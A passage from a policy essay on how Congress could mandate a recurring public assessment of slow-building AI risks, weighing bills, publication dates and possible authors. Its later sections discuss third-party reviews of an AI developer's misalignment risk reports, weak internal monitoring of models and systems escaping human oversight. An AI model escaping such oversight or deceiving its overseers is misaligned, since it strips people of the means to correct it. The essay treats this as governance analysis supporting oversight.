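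Section 1535 expires on 31 December 2027, eleven months after the report is due and ten months before the next presidential election. It does not require a second report. Congress could still make the duty permanent, as it did with the Quadrennial Defense Review, which also began as a single exercise. It would have to act within the next year.

Three proposals would require recurring reports. The *China AI Power Report Act*, which Senators Husted and Warner introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2026, has the narrowest subject. It would require a report on China's chips, models, robots, funding and research within 180 days of becoming law, and then one a year for three years. It is also the best drafted of the three for tracking trends. The secretaries of commerce and state would write the reports, which must include year-over-year trends for several industries and compare China's figures with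 American ones. The unclassified part must include certain numbers, such as how many AI chips leading Chinese companies made in the previous year, unless secrecy rules prevent it.

Two of the bill's questions about China are close to the slow-building cases. One would require a description of how far Chinese society uses each important Chinese model, including in health care, the power grid and transport. The other would require an estimate of Chinese models' share of the world market. The bill has no equivalent requirement for the United States, so it would not inform Congress how far American hospitals and power companies depend on American models, or how few companies supply them. A drafter could copy the two questions almost word for word and change the country.

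U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, covers far more of the risks. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy that developers of the largest models would have to join or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to assess whether the tested systems could escape human oversight, threaten economic competition and jobs, or undermine civil liberties. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

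The last proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Harrigan offered in June to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. It would create a Pentagon initiative to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields. The initiative would run scenario exercises on sudden crises and write response plans for them. The Pentagon would have to report to the armed services committees every year, with no end date, and explain any benchmark it had missed. The amendment covers acute risk well but barely addresses slow decline. It would also have the Pentagon assess whether to build AGI in one centralised, highly secure project, which would itself concentrate control.

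Harrigan's amendment would need to be in the final defence act to take effect. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on one text.

| Measure | Standing | Does it recur? | Risks beyond rivals' progress | Public form | End date |
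|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 | Law since December 2025 | No; one report, due 31 January 2027 | Human control of the Pentagon's own AI | Pentagon must publish the unclassified part | 31 December 2027 |
| China AI Power Report Act | Bill, introduced 2026 | Yearly, four reports | None inside the United States | Unclassified, with a minimum set of figures | After the fourth report |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill, introduced September 2025 | Plan updated at least yearly | Loss of control, infrastructure, competition, jobs, civil liberties | No duty to publish | Seven years after enactment |
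| AGI preparedness amendment | Offered June 2026 | Yearly | Sudden crises caused by advanced AI | No duty to publish; includes a classified annex | None |

No measure in the table would give the public a recurring report on all three slow-building cases.

### A mandate for the 2028 assessment

Congress could use the same kind of bill for the running example. Basumallik and colleagues describe the defence act as one of the few bills that must pass every year. But the act for fiscal 2028 would probably not become law until December 2027, only eleven months before the vote. A separate bill early in 2027 would give the assessment's authors much more time, if it could pass.

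The draft below leaves the name of the responsible official and the exact publication date blank because each is a separate major decision.

| Clause | Draft duty | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Author | One named official signs the assessment and has staff and a budget line for it. | A committee that meets a few times and delegates the writing |
| Subject | The official covers sudden dangers, including loss of control, and the three slow-building cases, in the United States as well as abroad. | A report about China alone |
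| Definitions | The act defines its main terms. The official may propose changes after each edition, with reasons. | Disputes over what counts, or a new name that takes a system outside the duty |
| Repeated measures | Every edition includes the same indicators. If the official changes one, the old and new versions appear side by side once. | Topics that vanish without explanation |
| Company data | The largest AI developers supply the figures the indicators need, or pay a fine. | Gaps wherever a company declines to answer |
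| Dates | The official publishes on a fixed date, and by 31 January of each presidential election year publishes the outline, the indicators and the authors' names. | An administration that dismisses the authors quietly, years ahead |
| Publication | Congress and the public receive the full unclassified text on the same day. Secret material goes in an annex. The Library of Congress keeps every edition online. | A draft that nobody sees, or old editions that disappear |
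| Lateness | The official publishes all completed chapters and a written explanation within 30 days of a missed date. Congress withholds part of the office's administrative budget until the rest appears. Citizens may sue. | Delay that costs nothing |
| Duration | The duty covers the elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036, and ends on 31 December 2038 unless Congress renews it. | A single report with nothing to compare it with |
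| Reply | The government answers the findings by a set date. | Findings that nobody has to address |

The definitions need the most care. Section 1535 uses the term AGI without defining it, as the legal affairs site Lawfare notes, so the committee can decide what it is forecasting. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill defines a loss-of-control scenario too broadly, including any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators". A chatbot that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 would meet that test, and Congress would learn nothing from a count of such cases. Under the 2028 mandate, the assessment should count only cases in which people cannot readily correct or stop the system.

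Congress can also protect the mandate against changes in terminology by describing what the systems do and adding that the duty applies whatever agencies call them. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

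The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary demand a model's code, training data and weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The 2028 assessment needs much less. To track whether human oversight is shrinking, the government could ask each developer what share of AI-written code a person reads before it goes into use. A mandate limited to a few such questions would be easier to pass and would spare the government from guarding files that foreign spies would like to steal. Answering does need to be compulsory, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier agreements between a federal standards agency and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not cover every leading company.

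The publication clause is the most likely to meet resistance. Presidents of both parties have objected to laws that make executive officials report to Congress without White House clearance, because they regard supervising those officials as a constitutional power. If an executive agency writes the assessment, a future president may treat the same-day rule as advisory. The early milestones would then be the main safeguard, because if the outline and the list of authors do not appear on 31 January 2028, reporters and members of Congress will have nine months to ask why.

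Congress has recently made funding conditional on an agency delivering a document. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1509, which limits spending on a Pentagon command-and-control project until the defence secretary supplies a framework for measuring its progress. If a report is late, the AI mandate should withhold money for the responsible office's travel and administration, but not for model testing, because cutting testing would make the country less safe.

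The mandate's expiry at the end of 2038 is a compromise between early review and a series long enough to show a trend. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules on autonomous weapons, it could have them expire after one or two years, so that members have to revisit them before they go stale. That suits rules, which take effect at once. A series of measurements is of little use until the second edition, and two editions give only one change, which could be noise. At least three are needed to distinguish a trend from a bad year. The definitions can still change after each edition, so the law need not go stale in the meantime. The end of 2038 also comes after a midterm election, so the decision on renewal would not fall during a presidential handover. If Congress renewed the mandate, the assessment team would have nearly two years to prepare the 2040 edition.

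## Choosing the date within the electoral cycle

The draft mandate does not yet set a publication date. In a country with fixed elections, lawmakers can choose among four dates: about a year before the vote, between the election and the inauguration, about a year into the new term, and halfway through it. The date determines which politicians receive the findings in time to use them, and which politicians have both the power and a motive to hide them. It also determines when work has to begin. Tama found that four-yearly reviews in US government departments took 10 to 18 months, and the table applies that range to the running example.

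| Publication | Drafting starts | Who can use it | Who can bury it | Effect on candour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027, a year before the vote | May 2026 to January 2027 | Candidates, voters, Congress | The administration whose record it covers | Strong pressure to soften bad news |
| December 2028, before the inauguration | June 2027 to February 2028 | The president-elect's team, the new Congress | The outgoing administration, until 20 January | No votes left to lose, but a new boss to please |
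| January 2030, a year into the term | July 2028 to March 2029 | New appointees | The new administration | Easy to blame predecessors, harder to question the new president's plans |
| January 2031, halfway through the term | July 2029 to March 2030 | Congress, and candidates for 2032 | A settled administration with two years left | Bad news reflects on the current president |

### What voters reward

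Governments have a reason to dislike reports about slow dangers, especially near an election, because voters may not reward them for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared county votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in each county on disaster relief and preparedness. The president's party gained votes where relief spending was higher. Healy and Malhotra detected no gain from preparedness spending, although they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. Preparedness budgets were much smaller than relief budgets, so any effect on votes would have been harder to detect.

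Later work complicates the idea that voters are simply short-sighted. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) found that the German government's response to the Elbe flood of August 2002 raised the governing Social Democrats' vote by about seven percentage points in the affected areas that year. About a quarter of the gain remained in the 2005 election, and none in 2009. These voters remembered for longer than Healy and Malhotra's title implies, but they were still rewarding relief.

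Gailmard and Patty (2019) accept that governments underspend on prevention but explain it differently. In the mathematical model in *Preventing Prevention*, voters are fully rational, but politicians still spend too little because voters cannot tell whether a politician who spends on prevention has seen a real danger or is wasting money.

If voters do not value prevention, a report before an election will not make them reward a candidate who promises closer checks on AI-written code. If they value it but cannot judge who is right, a report with trustworthy figures could help them. The disaster data fit both explanations, so a designer should not count too heavily on voters responding to the report. Prevention is also harder to judge for AI than for flooding. Floods recur, so people eventually see whether a levee held, but a government that keeps people checking the work of AI agents may never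 have a visible success to point to.

### About a year before the vote

Wales has the closest existing model. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created an independent commissioner who must publish a report about a year before each election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The First Minister appoints the commissioner, but ministers do not write the report. In the *Future Generations Report 2025*, Commissioner Derek Walker told candidates for the May 2026 election to set out a vision for the next fifty years as well as their commitments for the next five.

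Walker concluded that the Welsh public sector was not adequately prepared to use AI or manage its risks. He noted that public bodies had not included AI in the well-being objectives that the act requires them to set, and that nobody was coordinating how they used it. He recommended that the Welsh Government set up a commission on AI's impact across public services, workforce planning and digital infrastructure. His one-page finding covers discrimination, privacy and the energy that data centres use, but not loss of control or the concentration of power in a few firms. It does suggest an indicator that a later commissioner could repeat, which is how many of the 56 public bodies under the act have an objective that covers AI.

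The government took most of the year to answer. Hutt (2025), the minister responsible, gave an initial response in July and said ministers would consider each recommendation in more detail over the autumn. By March 2026 the Welsh Government (2026) had published a table answering the 46 recommendations Walker had addressed to it. Two months later the voters replaced that government, so the people who had worked through the recommendations could no longer carry them out. By September, *What has Plaid Cymru achieved for the environment* (Buckland-Jones, 2026) was reviewing the new government's first 100 days.

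It is hard to tell how much the AI recommendation influenced the parties or the new ministers. In the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (July 2026), Walker wrote that his recommendations were already producing tangible changes. But he was judging his own work, and the areas he listed, such as health, food and fair pay, did not include AI.

In November the new government took over the decision on a very large data centre in Cardiff less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet, according to *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* (Shipton, 2026). Campaigners' opposition to the project probably explains the intervention better than a report from the previous year does. Nine days later, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres in Wales* (Price, 2026)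 reported that Walker wanted approvals to stop until national guidance and safeguards were in place. He had asked for a clear national direction on AI a year and a half earlier, and was still asking for guidance on data centres alone.

Australia and New Zealand publish much closer to the vote, but cover only the economy and public finances. Australia's Charter of Budget Honesty Act 1998 requires the heads of the Treasury and finance departments to publish an economic and fiscal outlook within ten days of the formal start of an election. New Zealand's Treasury must publish its economic and fiscal update between 20 and 30 working days before polling day. Both countries adopted the practice after a new government took office and found the public finances worse than voters had heard. In Britain, which has no such rule, the official forecaster concluded after the 2024 election that the Treasury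 had not told it about £9.5 billion of spending pressures before that spring's budget.

These updates protect candour because senior officials sign a declaration that the figures reflect their best professional judgement. A minister who wanted more favourable figures would have to ask an official to sign something false weeks before a possible change of government. The updates can be produced quickly because the treasuries already forecast the same quantities several times a year. No comparable set of forecasts exists for AI yet, so the first AI assessment could not work this way, though later editions might have a short update of the indicators before polling day.

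In the United States, a report published in November 2027 would reach candidates just before the first primaries, while they are still writing their programmes. It would also cover the Trump administration's record on AI, which the president's party will be defending in the campaign even though the Constitution bars him from a third term. If officials who answer to the president write the report, they will feel more pressure to soften it that year than in any other.

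### Between the election and the inauguration

After the vote, the outgoing administration no longer faces an election. The president-elect's team is hiring, reading briefings and setting priorities, so this is a good time for it to receive a public assessment.

The main advantage of publishing before an inauguration is that the new administration can ignore the report but cannot cancel it, as the history of Global Trends shows. The January 2017 edition came out in the last days of the Obama administration, so it was already public when President Trump's first team took office. Gabbard could cancel the 2025 edition because it was still a draft. A report planned for after an inauguration can still be published, as the 2021 edition was in President Biden's first months, but this depends on the goodwill of people who had no part in the work.

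In December, an outgoing president whose party has lost may want the report to embarrass the winner, and one whose party has won may want it to protect a successor. Career officials who expect to stay may want to please the incoming president. The election may also still be undecided. In 2000 the Supreme Court did not settle it until 12 December, and a report published that week would have had little chance of attention.

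### About a year into the term

The best evidence for waiting comes from American defense reviews. *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (Cohen, 2018), a RAND study, draws on documents and interviews with senior officials to examine a dozen major reviews from the end of the Cold War to 2014. Cohen found that reviews tended to matter more when an administration produced them early. New officials want to signal a change of course and have not yet committed to much. Second-term officials would have to overturn their own plans, which they usually prefer not to do. An early review can also influence more of the administration's budgets.

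The RAND study warns against starting a review too soon. The 2001 defence review began before the new political leaders were in place, and much of the work went to waste. In 1997 the incoming defence secretary, William Cohen, found that the bureaucracy had already narrowed his choices. The study therefore recommends starting once most political appointees have settled in, with a target date about a year into the administration.

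This advice is sensible for a defence review, but the evidence for it is limited. A dozen cases cannot separate the effect of timing from that of a secretary who takes a personal interest, which Cohen also found to be important, and he judged the influence of all these reviews to be smaller than people presume. His reasoning also depends on the purpose of a defence review, which is to set out what an administration wants to do, so the administration's own people have to shape it. An AI assessment describes what is happening, such as what share of AI-written code a person reads, and that can be measured before a new defence secretary takes office. The advice applies better to the government's reply to the assessment, which has to reflect the new administration's priorities.

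Cohen also largely agrees with earlier proposals to stop requiring a review in an administration's second term. For AI this would be a mistake, because eight years could pass between editions if a president won re-election, and readers would lose the comparison that lets them see slow trends.

A report published a year into a president's term would also miss the agencies' planning cycle, which ends with their strategic plans in February of the second year. Government Executive's *Only Long-Term Planning Can Counter Short-Term Thinking* gives the timetable for the 2017 cycle, when first drafts went to the White House budget office in June, eight months before the final plans were due. On the same timetable, drafts after the next election would be due in June 2029 and final plans in February 2030, so an AI assessment published in January 2030 would leave agencies only weeks to change their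 plans. According to the article, the departments' four-yearly reviews have the same problem, because Congress and the departments set the review dates separately from the plan dates.

New ministers tend to speak frankly about their predecessors' failures. Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis came out in July 2025, a year after the general election that brought Labour to power. In the UK Government's foreword, McFadden wrote that "years of underinvestment in public services" had made the harm from Covid-19 worse, then described how the new government's programme was rebuilding the country. These claims may be true, but they give the opposition a reason to treat the whole document as partisan, including the analysis, which deserves better. A new American administration could write a similar foreword about AI and be less frank about its own plans to speed up development.

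The report could also simply be late, as the homeland security review due at the end of 2017 was.

### Halfway through the term

Cohen found some evidence that presidential campaigns use reports even when they come out in the middle of a term. Congress set up independent panels to examine the Pentagon's reviews of 2010 and 2014, both midterm election years. Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign adopted the first panel's figure for the number of ships the Navy needed. In 2016 the press reported that both the Trump and Clinton campaigns had used the second panel's work.

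Candidates may find an AI assessment harder to use than those panels' reports. The panels had no fixed budget to work within, and Cohen found that they tended to ask for more of everything and avoid hard choices. A candidate who wants to look strong on defence can easily adopt a demand for more ships. Fewer candidates might adopt a finding that companies should slow down until people can check their systems' work.

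Two-year-old findings can still be accurate if they concern trends. Cohen collected 66 checkable predictions from the reviews and judged 40 true, 12 partly true and 8 false. It was too early to assess the other 6. Most of the correct predictions described long-term trends, such as the growth of China's military power. The reviews did not mention most of the shocks that led to American military action, including the attacks of 11 September 2001. This is mildly encouraging for an assessment of slow-building risks, although AI changes faster than armies do.

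A settled administration has many ways to play down a report, including the choice of release date. In November 2018, about two weeks after the midterm elections, the first Trump administration released a major volume of the National Climate Assessment on the Friday after Thanksgiving, when many Americans are shopping or travelling. President Trump said a few days later that he did not believe its findings on the economic cost of climate change. Newspapers covered the report widely anyway, so the timing may have hurt the administration more than it helped. But the episode shows that a government legally required to publish a report can still choose a day when fewer people are likely to notice it, unless the law sets the date.

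### Movable elections and changes of leader

A drafter in Britain cannot count back from polling day, because nobody knows when it will be. McFadden promised a new Chronic Risks Analysis before the end of this Parliament, which is a weak kind of deadline. He moved to another department two months later, and in July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, becoming the country's seventh prime minister in a decade (AsiaOne, *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns*, 2026). Burnham began changing how the government works on his first full day (Johnstone, *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government'*, 2026).

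Civil Service World's *Finally, an Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026) reports the main change, a new office at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office, which is also part of the centre, had written the analysis with the Government Office for Science. The promise formally stands, because a change of prime minister does not end a Parliament. But the minister who made it and the prime minister he served have both left their posts, and no law requires their successors to keep it.

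Even officials who want to publish before the election would struggle to schedule the work. If they assume that the Parliament will run until August 2029 and that drafting takes 10 to 18 months, they can wait until sometime between February and October 2028 to begin. If an election were held in May 2028, they would have a few chapters written at most. Parliaments often end early. The one elected in 2015 lasted two years, and its successor about two and a half.

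There are better ways to write the duty. A law could count forward from the last election and set a deadline of, say, 18 months after a new Parliament first meets, which both of those short Parliaments would have reached. It could name a calendar date every three or four years and accept that editions will fall at different points in the political cycle. Or it could copy Australia, whose elections also move, and require a short update of existing figures when an election formally starts. Counting forward is probably best for a first full assessment of AI, because the authors know their deadline from the start.

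A change of leader is a smaller problem in the United States. If a president dies or resigns, the vice-president takes over and the election date stays the same, as would an assessment date set in statute.

### The date for the 2028 assessment

The first edition cannot realistically come out in November 2027, because even the fastest drafting would have to begin next month, in January 2027, and Congress has not yet passed a mandate. January 2030 is feasible, but it would give a new administration a year to delay the report or change its authors, and agencies would already have drafted their plans. January 2031 has the same weakness and would leave the new president without an assessment for half the term.

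That leaves the weeks after the election. The law should require publication on the first Monday in December after each presidential election, which in 2028 is 4 December. If the report were late, the draft mandate would require the completed chapters to be published within 30 days, by 3 January 2029, while the outgoing administration is still in office. A new president could dismiss the findings but would have no draft to cancel, and agencies would have about six months to use the findings before their own draft plans were due.

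The authors should finish the assessment before they know who has won the election. They could deposit the final text with the Library of Congress by 31 October 2028 and publish it unchanged in December, so that neither the winner nor the loser could influence it after the result. Somebody might leak it in the last week of the campaign. Congress could also reasonably ask why voters should not see a finished report, but if the report were due out days before the vote, the administration would have its strongest reason to interfere with the drafting.

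| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By mid-2027 | Congress passes the mandate in a separate bill |
| June to December 2027 | Drafting begins |
| 31 January 2028 | The responsible official publishes the outline, the indicators and the authors' names |
| 31 October 2028 | The authors deposit the final text |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential election |
| 4 December 2028 | Publication |
| 3 January 2029 | Last day for a late report's completed chapters |
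| 20 January 2029 | The new presidential term begins |

Depositing the text early moves the latest safe start date from February 2028 to the end of December 2027. A separate bill in the first half of 2027 would therefore be much better than the defence act for fiscal 2028, which would leave only a few weeks to choose indicators and authors.

The main drawback is that Americans will vote in 2028 without the findings. Reporters can use the January outline to ask candidates about human oversight of AI, hospitals' dependence on it and the power of a few companies, but the candidates will not have to respond to any numbers. When voters next choose a president, in November 2032, the full assessment will be almost four years old. The new administration may also treat the first edition as its predecessor's work, especially if the presidency changes party. Congress could reconsider the date for later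 editions once the indicators exist. If the author proves as independent as the Welsh commissioner, publishing a year before the vote would be worth the extra political pressure.

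## Choosing who writes it

Publishing in December 2028 would stop a new president from cancelling the first edition, but the outgoing administration could still have shaped the text. How much influence it could have depends on the author. Governments have used five kinds of author for similar work: a central ministry, the intelligence community, officials with a legal duty to write independently of ministers, an outside commission, and an independent scientific body. None of these is strong on all four things an AI assessment needs from its author: access to secret and company information, an understanding of the technology, the freedom to publish bad news without losing a job, and readers in government who will use the result.

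### A central ministry

Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis was a joint project of the Cabinet Office, which knew how government works, and the Government Office for Science, which knew how to run scenario exercises about the distant future. According to the UK Government, the joint team consulted departments, the devolved nations and outside experts to choose the risks, and academics then challenged the evidence for each one. A central ministry can organise this process fairly easily because other departments have to deal with the ministry anyway. But the team's expertise was in foresight, and the specialists who test the most capable AI models worked at the AI Security Institute, which then belonged to another department.

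Of the 26 risks on the published list, only end-to-end encryption has no chapter. This technology scrambles messages so that even the company carrying them cannot read them. In a footnote, officials call it a fast-changing risk for national security and public safety and say their analysis is "under review". The government was in a dispute with Apple that year over access to customers' encrypted data. Officials may have needed more time, but ministers had a strong interest in what the chapter concluded, and civil servants cannot publish one that ministers want to hold back. Because the risk stayed on the list, readers could at least see that its analysis was missing.

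The American equivalent would be a White House office. It would have good access to departments, but the president could replace its staff at any time.

### The intelligence community

Intelligence agencies can learn things that foreign governments and laboratories want to hide, and they write quickly. The 2026 threat assessment used information up to 14 March and came out four days later. But an AI assessment most needs information about American companies, and the agencies' access is weakest there because American law restricts what they may collect.

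They also work for a director whom the president appoints and can dismiss. The 2025 threat assessment left out climate change for the first time in more than a decade. When Senator Angus King asked why at that year's hearing, Gabbard replied that the assessment focused on the most direct threats to Americans and that she did not recall telling analysts to omit the subject. The 2026 edition still has no heading for climate change and mentions extreme weather in only one bullet point, as an indirect cause of migration. It also hardly mentions election interference.

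These omissions are more defensible than critics usually allow. ODNI argues in the foreword that not every problem directly threatens the United States or matters equally, and that prioritising is especially important when the world is complicated. An assessment limited mainly to the coming year has to leave out a lot, and ODNI offers policymakers more in a classified setting. Gabbard says in her prepared remarks, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), that the assessment follows the order of priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy. Voters chose the president, and it is proper for intelligence officers to serve his priorities.

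A strategy is supposed to draw on an assessment of threats. If the strategy also determines what the assessment covers, officials will find it hard to tell the president that the strategy has missed something. The 2026 foreword also credits the fall in migration to "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border", which reads more like a campaign speech than intelligence analysis. A chapter on human oversight of AI could show the same deference.

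### Officials who write independently of ministers

New Zealand has tried to give civil servants some protection from ministerial influence. The Public Service Act 2020, as passed, required the head of each government department to produce a Long-term Insights Briefing, independently of ministers, at least once every three years on the trends, risks and opportunities the country may face. Department heads must consult the public on the choice of subject and again on the draft. The minister's role is to present the finished text to Parliament, where a committee can examine it. A government bill reopened the act in 2025, so anyone who copies this model should start from the current wording.

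The duty allows officials to raise subjects that a minister would prefer to avoid, but does not require them to. A department head still has to work with the minister every day, so a safe subject is easier for everyone. The business ministry's first briefing, in 2022, looked at how firms might use blockchain and AI and at companies with a social purpose. This was a reasonable subject, and a comfortable one for a ministry that promotes business. Because each department picks a new subject each time, nobody has to return to AI three years later and measure what has changed. The briefings also give departments no power to demand information from companies.

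The nearest American counterpart is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. By GAO's own count, agencies carry out roughly seven in ten of its recommendations within four years. Many of those are small administrative fixes, and a recommendation to slow the use of AI agents would meet more resistance.

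### An outside commission

Congress has often asked panels of outside experts to check the Pentagon's work. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, told senators in 2015 that the Pentagon's own review had become a routine staff exercise and tended to produce "a lovely coffee table book" listing everything that was important. Panels seem an obvious remedy, since their members do not need approval from anyone in the department.

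Cohen found that the panels were more hawkish than the official reviews because of who sat on them and because they didn't have to work within a budget. The panels still rarely proposed dramatic change, partly because a relatively closed circle of people wrote both kinds of review. Cohen lists those who had worked on three or more. Their experience is useful, but people who helped write the last strategy are unlikely to conclude that it was badly wrong. He also advises the Pentagon to use outside reports to fight for more money, which suggests that a panel has most influence when it recommends something a powerful reader already wants. The Air Force sponsored the study and may have had its own interest in how reviews turn out.

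The United States has already had an AI commission of this kind, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In 2021 it urged the government to raise spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. Congress adopted many of its proposals. The commission had technical expertise and a great deal of influence, but several members worked for companies that stood to gain from its advice. It closed later in 2021, so nobody had the job of checking its judgements in a second report.

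### An independent scientific body

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private, non-profit institutions that advise the US government. They choose their own committees and publish their findings whether or not an agency likes them. They also review other people's work, including drafts of the National Climate Assessment.

They are slow, however. A law that took effect in January 2021 ordered an Academies study of AI's impact on the workforce, and the report appeared in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT was released. Scientific bodies also tend to rely on published research, as the International AI Safety Report does, because companies have no duty to tell them anything more. Permanent bodies that monitor public finances or climate can work faster because they already have staff and data when each report is due.

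| Author | Secret and company information | Technical skill | Independence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central ministry | Government secrets; company data on request | Strong on method, borrowed on AI | Weak | Strong inside government |
| Intelligence community | Best on foreign laboratories, limited on American ones | Strong on cyber attacks and foreign militaries | Weak under a director who follows the president's priorities | Strong, with public hearings |
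| Officials independent of ministers | Their own department's records; GAO can also subpoena | Varies | Good, if they choose to use it | Moderate, through the legislature |
| Outside commission | Depends on its mandate | High, often from industry | Good towards the president, weaker towards industry | Strong when it asks for what Congress already wants |
| Independent scientific body | Mostly published research | High | Strong | Slow and indirect |

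### Getting evidence out of the companies

An author with government access can find the best evidence on most subjects. But a few companies hold most of the best evidence on advanced AI, and outsiders have so far seen it only when those companies agreed.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has the most experience with this kind of assessment. In early 2026 it ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside AI companies might act outside their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. METR then examined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, three more times, with a different kind of access each time.

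The first of these reviews came out in May. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the company's evidence alone. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research in key fields.

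In October, METR staff reviewed the chapter on misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal version. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

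For the third review, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to the end of October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. This bears on shrinking oversight because the more of the speed-up comes from AI, the more research people have to follow.

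METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

This deeper access came with redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had made no redactions to the October review, which drew on far less. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and such secrets may well be worth protecting, but the arrangement let the company decide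 how much of the evidence against its own claims the public would see.

Governments have also depended on permission to test models. In September 2026 the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament that the institute was testing the latest models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

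The institute is probably the strongest government testing body in the world, but for a few weeks its access depended on decisions in Washington. If a British assessment had been due that month, its authors would have had to write it despite the gap in access.

The US government's arrangements would not solve the problem for an American author. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new process between the government and the companies were confidential. By mid-October the administration had not published its framework for advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that this left unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. An executive agency may therefore already hold useful test results that Congress and the public cannot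 see.

### Experts with ties to the companies

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives them. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Ties like these might require an auditor to step aside.

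Gyges is right that the access is revocable, which is the most serious objection. The staffing complaint also has some force. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for those eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, to study one question at one company. The same effort at five companies would take one person more than two and a half years. The charge about independence is harder to judge. METR published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, including the possibility that its models had crossed the threshold, and told readers how much the company had removed. However, social ties can influence people without their noticing, and the group able to judge the most advanced models is at least as small as Cohen's circle of defence strategists.

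AI cannot easily replace the human reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a statement of the model's conflict of interest. A fast search through internal messages is a good way to find omissions, but the company trained the model and chose what it could read. An outside author could use the same method with a model from a different developer.

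A conflict-of-interest rule as strict as the one for auditors would probably exclude most of the people who understand the subject. Financial ties are easier to police than friendships. An assessment can bar its authors from holding shares in AI companies or taking pay from them, publish their personal ties, and keep anyone with a close tie to a company from working on findings about it. Company staff can still give evidence and comment on drafts.

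### What belongs in a classified annex

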